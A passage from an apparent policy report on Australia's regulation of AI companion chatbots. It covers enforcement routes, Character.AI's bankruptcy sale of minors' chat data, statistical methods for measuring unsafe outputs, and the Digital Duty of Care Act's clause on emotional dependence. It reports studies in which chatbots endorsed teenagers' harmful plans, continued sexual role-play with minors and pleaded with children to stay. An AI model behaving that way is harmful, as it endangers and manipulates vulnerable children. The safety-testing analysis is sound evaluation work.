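eSafety's alternative is to put pressure on companies that it can reach. A companion app needs other businesses to distribute it, help people find it and collect its subscriptions. Many of these businesses are large and have a presence in Australia.

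App stores have already helped eSafety act against a service based abroad. In August 2025 eSafety took its first action under the codes and standards, against OmeTV, an app that connected strangers by video. *Luck runs out for roulette-style video chat app* explains that eSafety sent a formal warning to the app's parent company in Portugal and reminded Apple and Google of their own duties. eSafety (2025) announced in October that both had removed the app from their Australian stores. This happened without a Portuguese court or a formal order against the stores.

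If a reminder isn't enough and certain legal conditions are met, eSafety can order a store to stop offering an app. Removing an app from a store doesn't usually delete it from phones that already have it, and doesn't affect a companion that runs in a web browser. The UK nudify services were websites, so no app store could have stopped them.

Search engines cover websites too, but the legal power doesn't suit chatbots well. A link deletion notice gives a search engine 24 hours, or longer if eSafety allows, to stop providing a link that enables access to class 1 material. This works best for a page that contains an illegal picture. A link to a companion leads to a sign-up page, and the restricted reply doesn't exist until a user asks for it. Some of what an erotic companion produces will be class 2 material, which the notices don't cover. eSafety did warn the nudify companies that it could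 have search engines delist them, so it evidently thinks the power extends to generative services. A search engine or a companion company might disagree, and there is no published court ruling on the point.

Delisting would mostly stop people who are looking for a type of service rather than a particular one. A teenager who searches for "AI girlfriend" may never find a delisted app, but one who has heard its name from a friend can still type in the address.

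Cutting off payments may be the most promising way to act against companies that ignore all other enforcement. eSafety cited an expert assessment that nudify services make tens of millions of dollars a year worldwide, and the Commissioner has called for measures to stop them making money. Many AI companion services also depend on subscriptions. But the codes cover eight sections of the online industry, and payment companies aren't among them. eSafety's guidance also lists no notice that it can send to payment companies, so although it can ask a card network to drop a customer, the network can refuse.

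Relying on payment companies also has disadvantages. It wouldn't affect free companions, and a card network that wants to avoid trouble might drop every erotic companion, including those that check ages and obey the code. Adults would then lose a lawful service through a private decision that they couldn't appeal to the tribunal.

Parliament has since given eSafety a more direct power over nudify services. The Commissioner can now issue removal and blocking notices for apps and websites mainly designed or used to make fake nudes, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*. The power should help with foreign companies that don't reply. It wouldn't normally apply to an AI companion, even one with no filters, because making fake nudes is rarely its main purpose.

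### When the provider goes bankrupt

Enforcement also depends on the company continuing to exist. Character.AI, the companion most popular with Australian children, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a company keep trading while it reorganises or sells its assets, so Character.AI still had to follow the Australian codes while it looked for a buyer.

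Character.AI found a buyer at an auction in early December. Its *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won with a bid of over US$32 million for the brand, apps, AI models and other assets. The bid includes US$24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a separate licence to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for US$20 million. The court still had to approve the sale.

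The buyer was less than three weeks old, its founders having registered it on 13 November, the day before Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder. Character.AI tried to keep the buyer's financial backer secret. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge insisted on disclosure, and that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. eSafety will therefore have to deal with a new company that has no record of running a chatbot.

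The buyer will have to obey the Australian codes if it offers the service in Australia, because they apply to whoever provides it. But in this kind of sale, the buyer generally takes the assets free of the seller's debts, and a regulator seeking a penalty for the seller's past breaches has to wait with the seller's other creditors. eSafety lists no action against Character.AI, so it probably has no penalty to collect in this case. Still, penalties do little to deter a company that expects to fail before it has to pay them.

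Voluntary safeguards are the least secure. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats, which went further than the code requires. If the new owner's filters were good enough, it could let teenagers have these chats again without breaking the code. Character.AI's chief executive has said in a press release that the new owner is committed to the company's safety standards, but that isn't an enforceable undertaking. eSafety could ask the buyer for one, and it has more influence before the new owner settles in than afterwards.

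The sale also included private conversations. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the company held data from more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to registered minors. Some children had told "therapist" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The data also included IP addresses, location information, and internal risk scores for users the company had flagged.

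The draft agreement put no limits on how the buyer could use or resell this material. According to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, it depended on a court order that would transfer the chats without asking users again, and Character.AI's privacy promises would end when the sale closed. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that an earlier version of the sale contract left out all nine safety and data conditions that 40 attorneys general had asked for. By late November the number of objectors had grown to 42, and they asked the court to at least exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information from any deal.

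Character.AI responded to part of this objection when it announced the auction result, saying that user data would move to the new owner but under-18s' accounts and data would not. That is an important concession, but it depends on Character.AI knowing who is under 18. If a 14-year-old signed up as an adult and the company's age checks missed her, her chats could be sold with the adults'. The same could happen to the chats of a 19-year-old who told a chatbot about her eating disorder when she was 16, unless the company sorts conversations by the user's age at the time. The attorneys general had asked for protection for chats that users "created when they were minors", which would cover what the 19-year-old wrote at 16.

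A bankrupt company that leaves children's data out of the sale still has to destroy that data or, if courts need it as evidence, keep it safe with a shrinking staff.

Character.AI told eSafety in 2025 that it used people's conversations to train its AI models, and those models are part of its bankruptcy sale. Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the court should pause the sale of the models and data until it knows how the company built the models and whether the company had a right to the data. A delay would reduce what creditors receive, because a chatbot loses value as its users leave. But once the new owner has the models, nobody can easily remove what the models learned from children's chats.

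It isn't clear who will protect Australian users. The published totals for the sale cover only US accounts. The attorneys general represent people in their own states, so their objections protect Australian children only if the terms of the sale apply worldwide. The online safety codes cover what a chatbot produces and who may use it, not the sale of old conversations. Privacy law covers that, under a different Australian regulator. That regulator would have the same difficulty as eSafety in enforcing an order against a company in Delaware.

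## Measuring whether a chatbot's outputs comply

To prove that a companion's filters are too weak, somebody has to find out how often restricted replies get past them.

Measuring a chatbot's compliance is harder than counting illegal posts on a social network, partly because the conversations are private. A chatbot's replies are also partly random, so the same message can get a safe reply in one test and restricted material in the next. The company may have changed the model or a filter between tests without telling anyone. Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation goes on. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) simulated children aged 7 to 11 and found that the quality of chatbots' replies fell over several exchanges, at worst by almost a full point on a five-point scale.

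### What a regulator can check

| What eSafety examines | What a good result proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The company's policy | The company has promised to restrict the material | Whether the chatbot keeps to the promise |
| The filter | It runs, and it catches a known share of the examples tried | Bad replies that don't resemble the examples |
| The process, such as test records and staffing | The company looks for failures and fixes those it finds | How many it hasn't found |
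| The rate of bad outputs in test conversations | How often that version failed in those conversations | Other versions, characters and users |

A published policy is the easiest evidence of compliance to check, but also the weakest. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) found that all ten of the general assistants it examined had a published policy on self-harm, compared with seven of 15 companions. In three of 30 test conversations, the assistants still failed to recognise that a young person needed help. The study also counted nine of the 25 services as having age verification, but its definition included typing in a date of birth, which the Australian codes don't accept.

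The Australian rules mostly regulate process and don't set an acceptable rate of bad replies, but a measured rate would still be useful evidence. A failure rate of 5%, for example, would be hard to reconcile with a company's claim that its risk is "immaterial". A low rate is less conclusive, since a company could have a safe model by luck without ever testing it.

### Tests of companion apps

Brewster and colleagues give the clearest comparison of companions with assistants. One investigator posed as an adolescent in three emergencies (suicidal thoughts, a sexual assault and substance use) and put the same prompts to each of the 25 chatbots, for 75 conversations in total. Two paediatricians scored the transcripts without knowing which chatbot each came from, then discussed their differences until they agreed. The article reports the agreed scores but not how often the paediatricians initially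 disagreed.

The paediatricians judged 22% of the companions' responses clinically appropriate, against 83% of the assistants'. Companions recognised the need for outside help in 40% of conversations and named a specific service in 11%, compared with 90% and 73% for assistants. Gaps this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. But each chatbot had only one conversation about each emergency, so the study can't show how much an app's responses vary between runs. Brewster and colleagues also finished their analysis in July 2025, before Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s and before the Australian code began.

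*The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (Clark, 2025) tested ten therapy and companion chatbots with simulated teenagers who proposed six harmful plans. The two companions endorsed 58% of the proposals, and the eight "therapists" endorsed 25%. All ten reacted to explicit talk of suicide or violence, but three supported a depressed girl's wish to die when she expressed it in a euphemism. Two companions are too few to represent the market, but the responses to the euphemism are a reason to be wary of filters that look for particular words.

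Two studies tested companion apps with vulnerable users who were not specifically children. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) reports that 15.2% of Replika's replies across 1,674 dialogues were harmful, and 62.5% in one eating-disorder scenario. The share of conversations with a harmful reply would be higher than 15.2%. If harmful replies occurred independently at that rate, about 80% of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one. They probably cluster in the worst conversations, so the real figure would be lower.

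The other study, *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), covers Replika and three Character.AI characters in conversations about suicide. The researchers ran ten trials for each combination of app, simulated user and stage of crisis, and counted a trial as seriously harmful if it contained at least five warning signs. Between 30% and 100% of trials were seriously harmful when the user was thinking about suicide, and between 70% and 100% when the user was planning it. The assistant Grok also reached 100% for every simulated user at the planning stage, so the problem isn't limited to companions. The simulated users the paper describes are adults, but the results are relevant to a 15-year-old who has told an app that she is 30.

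Much of the evidence about sexual content from AI companions comes from users. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) draws on reviews of Replika, including some by self-described minors, who often reported disgust at unwanted sexual messages. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) quotes a user whose character continued sexual role-play after the user had said they were underage. These accounts prove that such failures happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because people whose chats went well seldom write about them.

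### A larger test of general chatbots

In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 general-purpose models. They used developer interfaces, so the results describe the models and not any consumer app. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, and the team varied the teenager's behaviour to produce 983 versions. One language model played a teenager aged 13 to 17 for up to 20 exchanges, and another scored the chatbot against 22 safety criteria.

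The team ran the conversations with and without a prompt that gave the user's age range and instructed the chatbot to put safety first, refuse romantic role-play and avoid emotional dependence.

| Type of failure | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Crossing a romantic or sexual boundary | 26% | 5% |
| Helping with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
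| Missing indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Responding inadequately to self-harm | About 75% | About 75% |
| All 22 criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |

The prompt worked best against behaviour it specifically discouraged, and did not improve the chatbot's ability to notice a hint. An operator can add such a prompt in an afternoon, but much of the improvement on emotional dependence was partial. Only about 4% of cases fully met the standard without the prompt and 18% with it, and the other cases that did not fail were only partly satisfactory.

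The simulated teenager's behaviour also affected failure rates. When the teenager turned down outside help, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 percentage points without the prompt and 1.6 points with it. When the teenager objected to a chatbot's refusal, failures on drug misuse and mental health diagnosis each rose by about 12 points without the prompt. A test in which every simulated child politely accepts advice would therefore overstate a chatbot's safety.

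Mock and colleagues counted a chatbot as failing a criterion if it failed in any version of a scenario, so these percentages are not the share of bad conversations. In a comparison of individual versions without the prompt, the failure rate was 19.9% when the teenager accepted outside help and 23.7% when the teenager declined it.

These failure rates don't measure non-compliance in Australia either. A clinician would count missing a warning sign or encouraging emotional dependence as a failure, but the Australian code restricts neither. A test of compliance would need a scoring sheet written for the Australian categories, and would probably find much lower rates.

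### What a clean result proves

Suppose eSafety runs 300 independent test conversations with a companion app and finds no violations. If 1% of all the app's conversations broke the rules, the chance of 300 clean tests would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At 95% confidence, the result therefore rules out violation rates above about 1%, but not lower rates.

For *n* clean conversations, the exact upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

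| Clean test conversations | Highest true rate still allowed | Bad conversations in 10,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | About 2,600 |
| 75 | 3.9% | About 390 |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 1 |

The limit is not an estimate of the true rate, which could be zero. But finding no failures in 100 test conversations is weak evidence, since an app that fails in 1% of conversations would pass that test more than a third of the time. Whether a 1% failure rate would make the risk "immaterial" is a legal question. At that rate, if failures occurred at random, a child who has 50 conversations a month would have about a 40% chance of at least one bad conversation each month.

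Finding a few violations also gives only a rough estimate of the true rate. If 3 of 300 outputs break the rules, the observed rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

Conversations with the same companion character may not be independent. If a character either misbehaves nearly every time or never does, 300 conversations spread over ten characters amount to little more than ten observations. Even if none of them shows misbehavior, about a quarter of all characters could still be bad. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) reports more than 10 million user-made characters on Character.AI. A tester would do better to have one conversation with each of 300 characters, chosen at random but weighted by how much children use them. Only the company has those usage figures.

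### Test conversations and real ones

Researchers usually test the subjects that worry them most, so the failure rate in a test can be far higher than the rate in ordinary use. Suppose an app fails in 20% of conversations about self-harm and 0.1% of all others. If 2% of children's conversations concern self-harm, the app fails in about 0.5% of their conversations overall. Researchers who tested only conversations about self-harm would report a failure rate of 20%, which is correct for those conversations but far too high for all conversations.

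The simulated children may not behave like real ones. *Safe-Child-LLM* (2025) uses 200 adversarial prompts, which are good for finding weaknesses but provide little evidence of what children ordinarily type. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (Murali, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) checked its simulated children against records of real children's language. This makes the wording more believable, but the simulated children could still raise topics that real children rarely mention.

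Clinicians rated the simulated teenager in *SAFE-Teen* as very realistic in seven of 12 assessments and mostly realistic in the other five, but no adolescents checked the replies. The conversations lasted at most 20 exchanges, whereas a companion may have months of memories about its user, which could make it more protective or more possessive.

Testers must also decide whether to mention an age. In the study by Arif and colleagues, hints that the speaker was a child improved chatbots' scores by 9% to 47%, and stating the age improved them further. A tester who says she is nine will therefore get safer replies than a nine-year-old who doesn't mention her age. The fairest approach is to test several kinds of account, including a child's account that the app treats as an adult's.

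Surveys avoid these problems because they ask real children. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, describes a survey of 3,466 US adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. In eSafety's survey, only 6% of the children who used chatbots reported harmful advice of any type. The surveys asked different populations different questions, and neither team could read the conversations to check whether the replies would meet a legal definition.

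### When another model does the scoring

Having people closely read 32,555 conversations would cost too much, so researchers use a language model as a judge. Its false alarms can outnumber the bad conversations it misses, which inflates the reported rate. Suppose 1% of conversations are bad, and the judge flags 90% of those and 2% of the harmless ones. In 10,000 conversations, it would flag 90 of the 100 bad ones and 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The reported rate would be 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate, and fewer than a third of the flagged conversations would actually be bad.

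The same judge has the opposite effect on a very unsafe chatbot. If half of all conversations were bad, it would report 46%. In general:

reported rate = true rate × share of bad conversations caught + (1 − true rate) × share of harmless conversations flagged

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can solve this for the true rate, but small uncertainties in those rates matter when violations are rare. If the judge in the first example wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless conversations instead of 2%, a reported rate of 2.9% would imply a true rate of about 1.6%.

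Missed violations also weaken a clean result. If a judge misses four in ten bad conversations, 300 conversations with no flags are consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 1.7%, instead of 1%. People can remove false alarms by reading every flagged conversation, but to find missed violations they also have to read a random sample of the conversations the judge passed.

Mock and colleagues tested their judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, against ten clinicians who reviewed 30 conversations, with three clinicians on each. At least two of the three agreed on 612 of 658 decisions, and the judge matched their majority view on 91% of those. But most of the decisions were about whether a criterion applied. For the 58 in which it did apply and the clinicians had to rate the reply, the agreement score was 0.66, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. That is decent for comparing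 chatbots, but weak support for a penalty against a company whose failure rate is close to a limit. The team also tested Claude models, so the judge was scoring models from its own developer. A regulator would be wise to use judges from more than one developer.

### Testing for an effect in Australia

A test of the Australian codes' effect on companions should compare outputs before and after 9 March 2026. Reuters' survey a week earlier is only a partial baseline, because its published results cover filters and age checks rather than how often chatbots gave bad replies. eSafety's progress announcements also count services rather than measure outputs. Enforcement had led eight of the most used nudify services to leave Australia, or to add age restrictions and stricter standards, according to The Queenslander's *Watchdog warns kids at risk from surging AI deepfakes* (2026). That is a real achievement,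 but it doesn't show what the remaining chatbots write.

Comparing chatbots' outputs in Australia before and after March could mislead, because models change everywhere. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* found that newer chatbots respond much better than older ones to explicit statements about suicide. An improvement in Australia after March might therefore have nothing to do with Australian law.

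Testers could allow for this by running the same conversations in the same week from Australia and from a country without similar rules, such as New Zealand. If an app fails in 5% of conversations in New Zealand and 2.5% in Australia, its Australian safeguards are the likely reason. Testers would need about 900 independent conversations in each country to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. This comparison would not detect improvements that a company made worldwide because of Australian pressure.

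### The Commissioner's call and the new Act

In November 2026, Inman Grant marked ten years as Commissioner by calling for regulators to have stronger technical skills and powers to examine platforms and AI systems independently. She argued that company policies and assurances can't establish whether safeguards work, according to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*. The studies of chatbots support her on that point. So does her experience with companion companies, because eSafety could publish their answers to its transparency notices but didn't test them.

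Testers with access to a system can also explain failures that outside testers can only count. Mock and colleagues examined the reasoning that nine chatbots saved before replying. Replies failed 66% of the time when the reasoning did not mention a risk, and 58% of the time when it included the risk but left out some of the steps the criterion required. When it included the risk and every required step, 14% failed. A company with that information would know to work on planning the steps as well as detecting risks. These figures are approximate, because saved reasoning can omit part of what produced a reply and an automated judge classified the reasoning.

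A lack of skills may be a bigger obstacle than a lack of powers. In an older text included in its *Log 199 Document Set* (2026), eSafety recommends auditing code and the interfaces that developers use, but concedes that these audits would need "a significant scaling of skills and capability". Inman Grant has also called compelled transparency "very labour-intensive" (quoted in iTnews' *Transparency is uncomfortable for big tech companies*), even though that work mainly involves reading companies' answers.

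The September exposure draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) deals with part of her request. It would let eSafety require a company to report its performance against "specified standards, benchmarks or other metrics". eSafety could then give every companion company the same test and compare the results. It would have to keep the test conversations secret and replace them often, or companies could train their models to pass.

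Section 199 of the draft would let eSafety demand information, evidence, documents and answers, but it doesn't mention access to a working model. The House of Representatives amended the bill before it passed, so the Act may differ from the draft on any of these points.

The bill also dealt with test identities, which the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) calls "sock puppet identities" and lists beside data access schemes, under the heading of research. A sock puppet is an invented user, such as a fictional 13-year-old with an account. Testers need such accounts to see what a child would see, but creating one usually breaks an app's terms of use, and a company that recognises the account can close it or give it unusually careful replies. The provision's value depends on who the Act allows to create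 these identities and whether it protects those testers from the companies.

The draft allowed rules that would make companies give approved researchers access to their records. A researcher would have to work for an Australian university, and an ethics committee would have to clear the project. These are sensible protections for children's conversations, but they would exclude most of the people who have produced the evidence so far, including the Boston paediatricians, the *SAFE-Teen* team and Reuters. Those groups could still run simulated conversations but couldn't check them against real ones. The draft delayed the research provisions until a year after royal assent, so if the Act kept that timetable, no one will get data this way before late November 2027.

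### Privacy and cost

Simulated conversations are much better for privacy because they contain no child's secrets. Real conversations are better evidence of what children experience, but removing names wouldn't make them anonymous, since children write about their schools, friends and families. As a reasonable compromise, the company could count restricted replies on its own systems, and approved researchers could read a small random sample there without taking copies. The children in that sample would still lose some privacy, and many would never know that their conversations had been read.

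Tests for sexual content also carry a legal risk. A tester who poses as a 14-year-old and receives an explicit reply may have caused the chatbot to produce material unlawful under the DIS Standard, even though the child is fictional. A careful tester would stop at the first sexual advance, and so would learn that the safeguard failed but not how far the chatbot would have gone. eSafety's staff and any researchers doing this work would need clear legal protection.

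Most of the effort is human reading. If a reader needs five minutes for each conversation, 300 conversations take 25 hours and 3,000 take 250, and a second reader doubles the hours. eSafety could manage this for the few companions most popular with children, but not for every app after every change of model.

A cheaper method would be for eSafety to make companies run the large tests, then repeat a random sample itself. Suppose a company reports no violations in 10,000 conversations. If the true rate is 1%, eSafety has about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation by repeating 300 of them. If the true rate is 0.1%, the chance falls to 26%, so the recheck would probably miss a report that only slightly understates the violation rate.

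## The digital duty of care and the clause on emotional dependence

The codes don't cover emotional manipulation, so a companion app could pass every test for restricted replies and still persuade a 12-year-old to give up her friends. Parliament tried to address this by passing the Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026 on 25 November 2026. The law makes companies responsible for reducing foreseeable risks on their services. The harms to children it covers include chatbots encouraging a child to depend on them instead of on people.

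### Why the government chose a duty

An independent statutory review of the Online Safety Act found the existing approach too narrow. Most of the current rules apply to individual items of content, which a company must classify and then remove, block or put behind an age check. The review, quoted in the Parliament of Australia's report on the under-16 rule, identified "vectors of harm not properly captured by a focus on content", such as contact and conduct. Contact includes an adult stranger befriending a child, and conduct includes a month of taunts that don't break any rule individually. A possessive AI companion is closer to the taunts, since each reply may be harmless while the pattern is harmful.

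According to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026), the review also concluded that Australia's framework, world-leading when it began in 2015, had not kept pace with changes online. A general duty is one remedy, because it requires companies to look for new risks themselves rather than wait for a code to list them.

The government released its response to the review on 14 April 2026, according to the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026). It published an exposure draft on 8 September, gave the public two weeks to comment, and introduced the bill on 15 October. The House of Representatives passed the bill with 23 amendments on 28 October. The opposition Coalition was against the bill, so the government needed the Greens' support in the Senate and reached a deal with them on 24 November. The Senate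 passed the bill the next day by 36 votes to 23, and the House agreed to the final version by 97 to 43, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026).

### What companies have to do

The law requires a provider to do what is reasonably practicable to give Australians a safe online environment. It covers social media, messaging, games, search engines, app stores, hosting, internet providers, and services that generate material with AI, including chatbots, according to *Australia Passes Digital Duty of Care Law* (Faisal, 2026). The provider of an AI companion therefore has the same basic duty whether the companion is a stand-alone app or a feature of a social network. Low-risk services are exempt, such as the websites of a café or a bookkeeper, two examples given by the Communications Minister, Anika Wells.

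The Point's *What is the Digital Duty of Care, and will it work?* (2026) describes the bill as it stood a week before it passed. The bill defined a safe environment as one in which Australians are "protected from seriously harmful material and conduct". Material it treated as seriously harmful to anyone included child sexual abuse material, deepfake nudes, revenge pornography, and encouragement of violence, self-harm or terrorism. A separate list for children included pornography, bullying, and the promotion of hostile attitudes towards women or gender equality. It also covered anything else "that may cause serious harm to children".

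The first list appears to fix a weakness in the codes, which let a company respond to the risk of self-harm material just by checking ages. Under the new duty, encouraging self-harm is a serious harm for adults as well, so an age check alone shouldn't be enough.

Australian work health and safety law also uses the standard of "reasonably practicable". Under that law, an employer weighs how likely and severe an injury would be, what it knows or ought to know about the hazard, and what it could do about it. The employer considers cost last, and cost is an excuse only if it is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The bill had its own section, 26A, on the matters to take into account, and the Senate committee's report discusses privacy and cost under that heading. Courts might not treat cost as strictly as they do in workplace cases.

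For a companion company, the standard will probably depend on how much the available fixes cost. A short safety prompt sharply reduced failures on emotional dependence in the *SAFE-Teen* tests and costs almost nothing to write, so even a company with seven employees would struggle to justify not having one. It could more easily justify not employing psychologists to read conversations, which would be expensive and intrude on users' privacy.

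Companies must also assess their risks every year, and the assessment must cover what Wells calls "addictive tools", according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026). *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026) gives endless scroll and popularity meters as examples. These are features of social media feeds, whereas a private companion keeps its users through memory, flattery and messages sent when they have been away. A sensible risk assessment would treat these as addictive features too, but a company reading the law narrowly could argue that they are nothing like the usual examples.

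The same mismatch affects the new "user empowerment tools". Social media platforms must give users an easy-to-find switch that turns off algorithmic feeds, but a private chat with one character has no feed. The nearest equivalent would be a switch that turns off the character's memory or its unprompted messages, and no published account of the law mentions one.

### Penalties

The government's original bill set the maximum penalty at $109 million, about twice the current maximum for a company that disobeys a direction under a code. ABC News reports that the Greens' amendments raised it to 5% of global revenue, but Stan and Information Age both give the penalty as $109 million or up to 5%.

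The difference matters a great deal for a companion company but hardly at all for Meta or Google. Five per cent of revenue is more than $109 million only if revenue exceeds $2.18 billion. For a company with revenue of $40 million, 5% is $2 million, less than a twentieth of the present maximum of $54.6 million. If the Act uses whichever figure is higher, as Australian competition law does, the same company could face $109 million. That reading is more likely, because the Greens were bargaining for tougher penalties and are unlikely to have cut them for every small company.

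### The right to sue

The Greens also secured a right for individuals and groups to sue a company that breaches its duty of care. Tina Popa, a law lecturer at RMIT University, noted that the original framework concentrated on preventing harm and gave people no dedicated way to seek compensation afterwards (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). An external complaints body will offer a quicker route for people who don't want to go to court.

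In Megan Garcia's case, the Florida judge had to consider whether Character.AI was a product and whether its output was speech. If an Australian mother brought a similar case, the court could probably avoid much of that argument, because the duty covers material and conduct as well as the design of the service. But she would still have to prove that the company breached its duty and that the breach caused the harm. eSafety can penalise a company without proving causation, which is where research on companions is weakest.

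*Digital duty of care laws* (Taylor, 2026) describes the new claims as covering "recognised psychological harm". That would presumably include a diagnosed depressive illness, but it might not include the case of a girl who spent a year talking to a chatbot and stopped seeing her friends, which is the situation the clause on emotional dependence is about.

Lawsuits can cost a large company more than regulators do. Information Age reports that Meta agreed to pay US$18 billion to settle claims by several US states that it had targeted young users with features designed to keep them engaged. But the states had large legal teams, and Meta can pay. A family suing a small overseas companion company would have the same trouble as eSafety in collecting the money, and if the company were bankrupt, the family would have to wait with the other creditors.

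### Kate Chaney's amendment

The clause on chatbots came from Kate Chaney, an independent MP, and the government accepted it in the House. The night before the vote, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had said that stories of people calling a chatbot their best friend should be a wake-up call for every member of parliament. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026) quotes the amendment from a report in the Guardian. It has four elements:

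1. There is "material or conduct" by an AI chatbot.
2. It "simulates emotional intimacy".
3. It also "encourages or fosters a child's dependence on it".
4. The dependence is "in place of human relationships".

This wording is from October, and the reported terms of the later deal with the Greens include no change to it, so it is probably the wording of the Act. Bot Mutiny points out that the quoted text requires both intimacy and dependence. Some descriptions are much looser. Stan, for example, writes that chatbots "will be barred from building emotional intimacy with children", which would make an affectionate reply unlawful even if it led the child back to her friends.

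The clause extends the bill's definition of harmful material and conduct but doesn't stop children from using chatbots, as Telecompaper explains. The company must still do what is reasonably practicable. One reply that encourages a child's emotional dependence would not automatically put it in breach, just as one reply containing restricted material doesn't under the codes.

The catch-all might have covered some of this behaviour, but eSafety would then have had to show that a chatbot's affection "may cause serious harm". A company could reasonably have replied that nobody has established this. Parliament has apparently settled that question by naming emotional dependence in the law, so eSafety needs to prove only that the chatbot behaves as described.

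#### What the four elements mean

"Conduct" may be the most useful word in the clause. The codes deal with material, so an official has to find a reply bad enough to restrict. Conduct can include a pattern, such as a character that acts sad every time a child mentions her friends, or an app that sends "I miss you" at midnight whenever she has been away for a day.

Emotional intimacy is harder to define. A character that says "I love you" clearly simulates it. A chatbot that remembers a child's exam and asks how it went is doing what a good teacher does, and few people would call that intimate. For cases between these two, a court will have to decide whether intimacy depends on what the chatbot says it feels, how it makes the child feel, or how much the child tells it.

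"Encourages" and "fosters" seem to cover different things. A chatbot encourages dependence if it tells a child that she needs it. It could foster dependence without saying so, by being available at all hours and agreeing with everything. Encouragement is visible in the transcript, but proving that a chatbot fosters dependence may require evidence about how children change over time, which is much harder to get.

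The last element limits the clause to dependence that takes the place of relationships with people. A boy who talks to a character for an hour a day and then plays football with his friends may depend on it, but it hasn't replaced them. A boy with no friends is a harder case, because the company could argue that he had no relationships for the chatbot to replace. Accepting this argument would leave the loneliest children with the least protection, so a court would have good reason to include the friendships a child might otherwise have made.

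### Three chatbots under the clause

The table applies the wording to three products that a child might use. No court or regulator has interpreted the wording, so the results are based only on a reading of the quoted text.

| Element | Friendly homework assistant | Companion that pleads with a child to stay | Therapeutic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulates emotional intimacy | Probably not | Yes | Possibly, if it claims to care about the child |
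| Encourages or fosters dependence | Perhaps, for schoolwork | Yes, if it does so regularly | Perhaps, through daily check-ins |
| In place of human relationships | Not usually | Likely, if it also competes with friends or family | Only if it keeps the child from seeking other help |
| Likely result | Outside the clause | Within the clause | Depends on whether it directs the child to people |

#### The homework assistant

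Suppose a 13-year-old uses a cheerful assistant every afternoon. It knows her name, praises her essays and jokes about fractions. She may come to rely on it so heavily that she can't write a paragraph alone. That is a problem for her education, but this clause doesn't cover it. The assistant hasn't simulated intimacy, even if her father has stopped helping with her homework.

The answer changes if she starts telling the chatbot how lonely she is, and it replies that it will always be there for her and that she needn't bother with people who don't listen. The quoted clause depends on what a chatbot does, so calling the product a study tool wouldn't protect the company. Under the codes for social networks and messaging services, by contrast, what the chatbot was designed for matters.

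Telecompaper describes the amendment differently, as covering chatbots "designed to" simulate intimacy and encourage dependence. If that were the legal test, the company could answer that it hadn't designed its chatbot to do those things. This uncertainty affects more children than any other in the clause, because far more of them confide in assistants than in AI companions.

#### The companion that pleads

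A character that says "please don't go, I'll be so lonely" when a child wants to sleep is clearly simulating intimacy. One such plea encourages the child to stay for another ten minutes, but it is less certain that it encourages dependence. The case for dependence is strong if the character pleads every night, tells the child that nobody else understands her, or praises her for cancelling plans.

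eSafety's survey of children gives some idea of how the clause would fit real complaints. The most common complaint about control, that a chatbot tried to keep a child talking, might not satisfy the third and fourth elements by itself. A chatbot that claims to be the only one who understands a child comes close to replacing other people. One that suggests she won't be okay without it is encouraging dependence, though not necessarily substitution. All three together would make a convincing case, but the clause fits the most frequent complaint least well.

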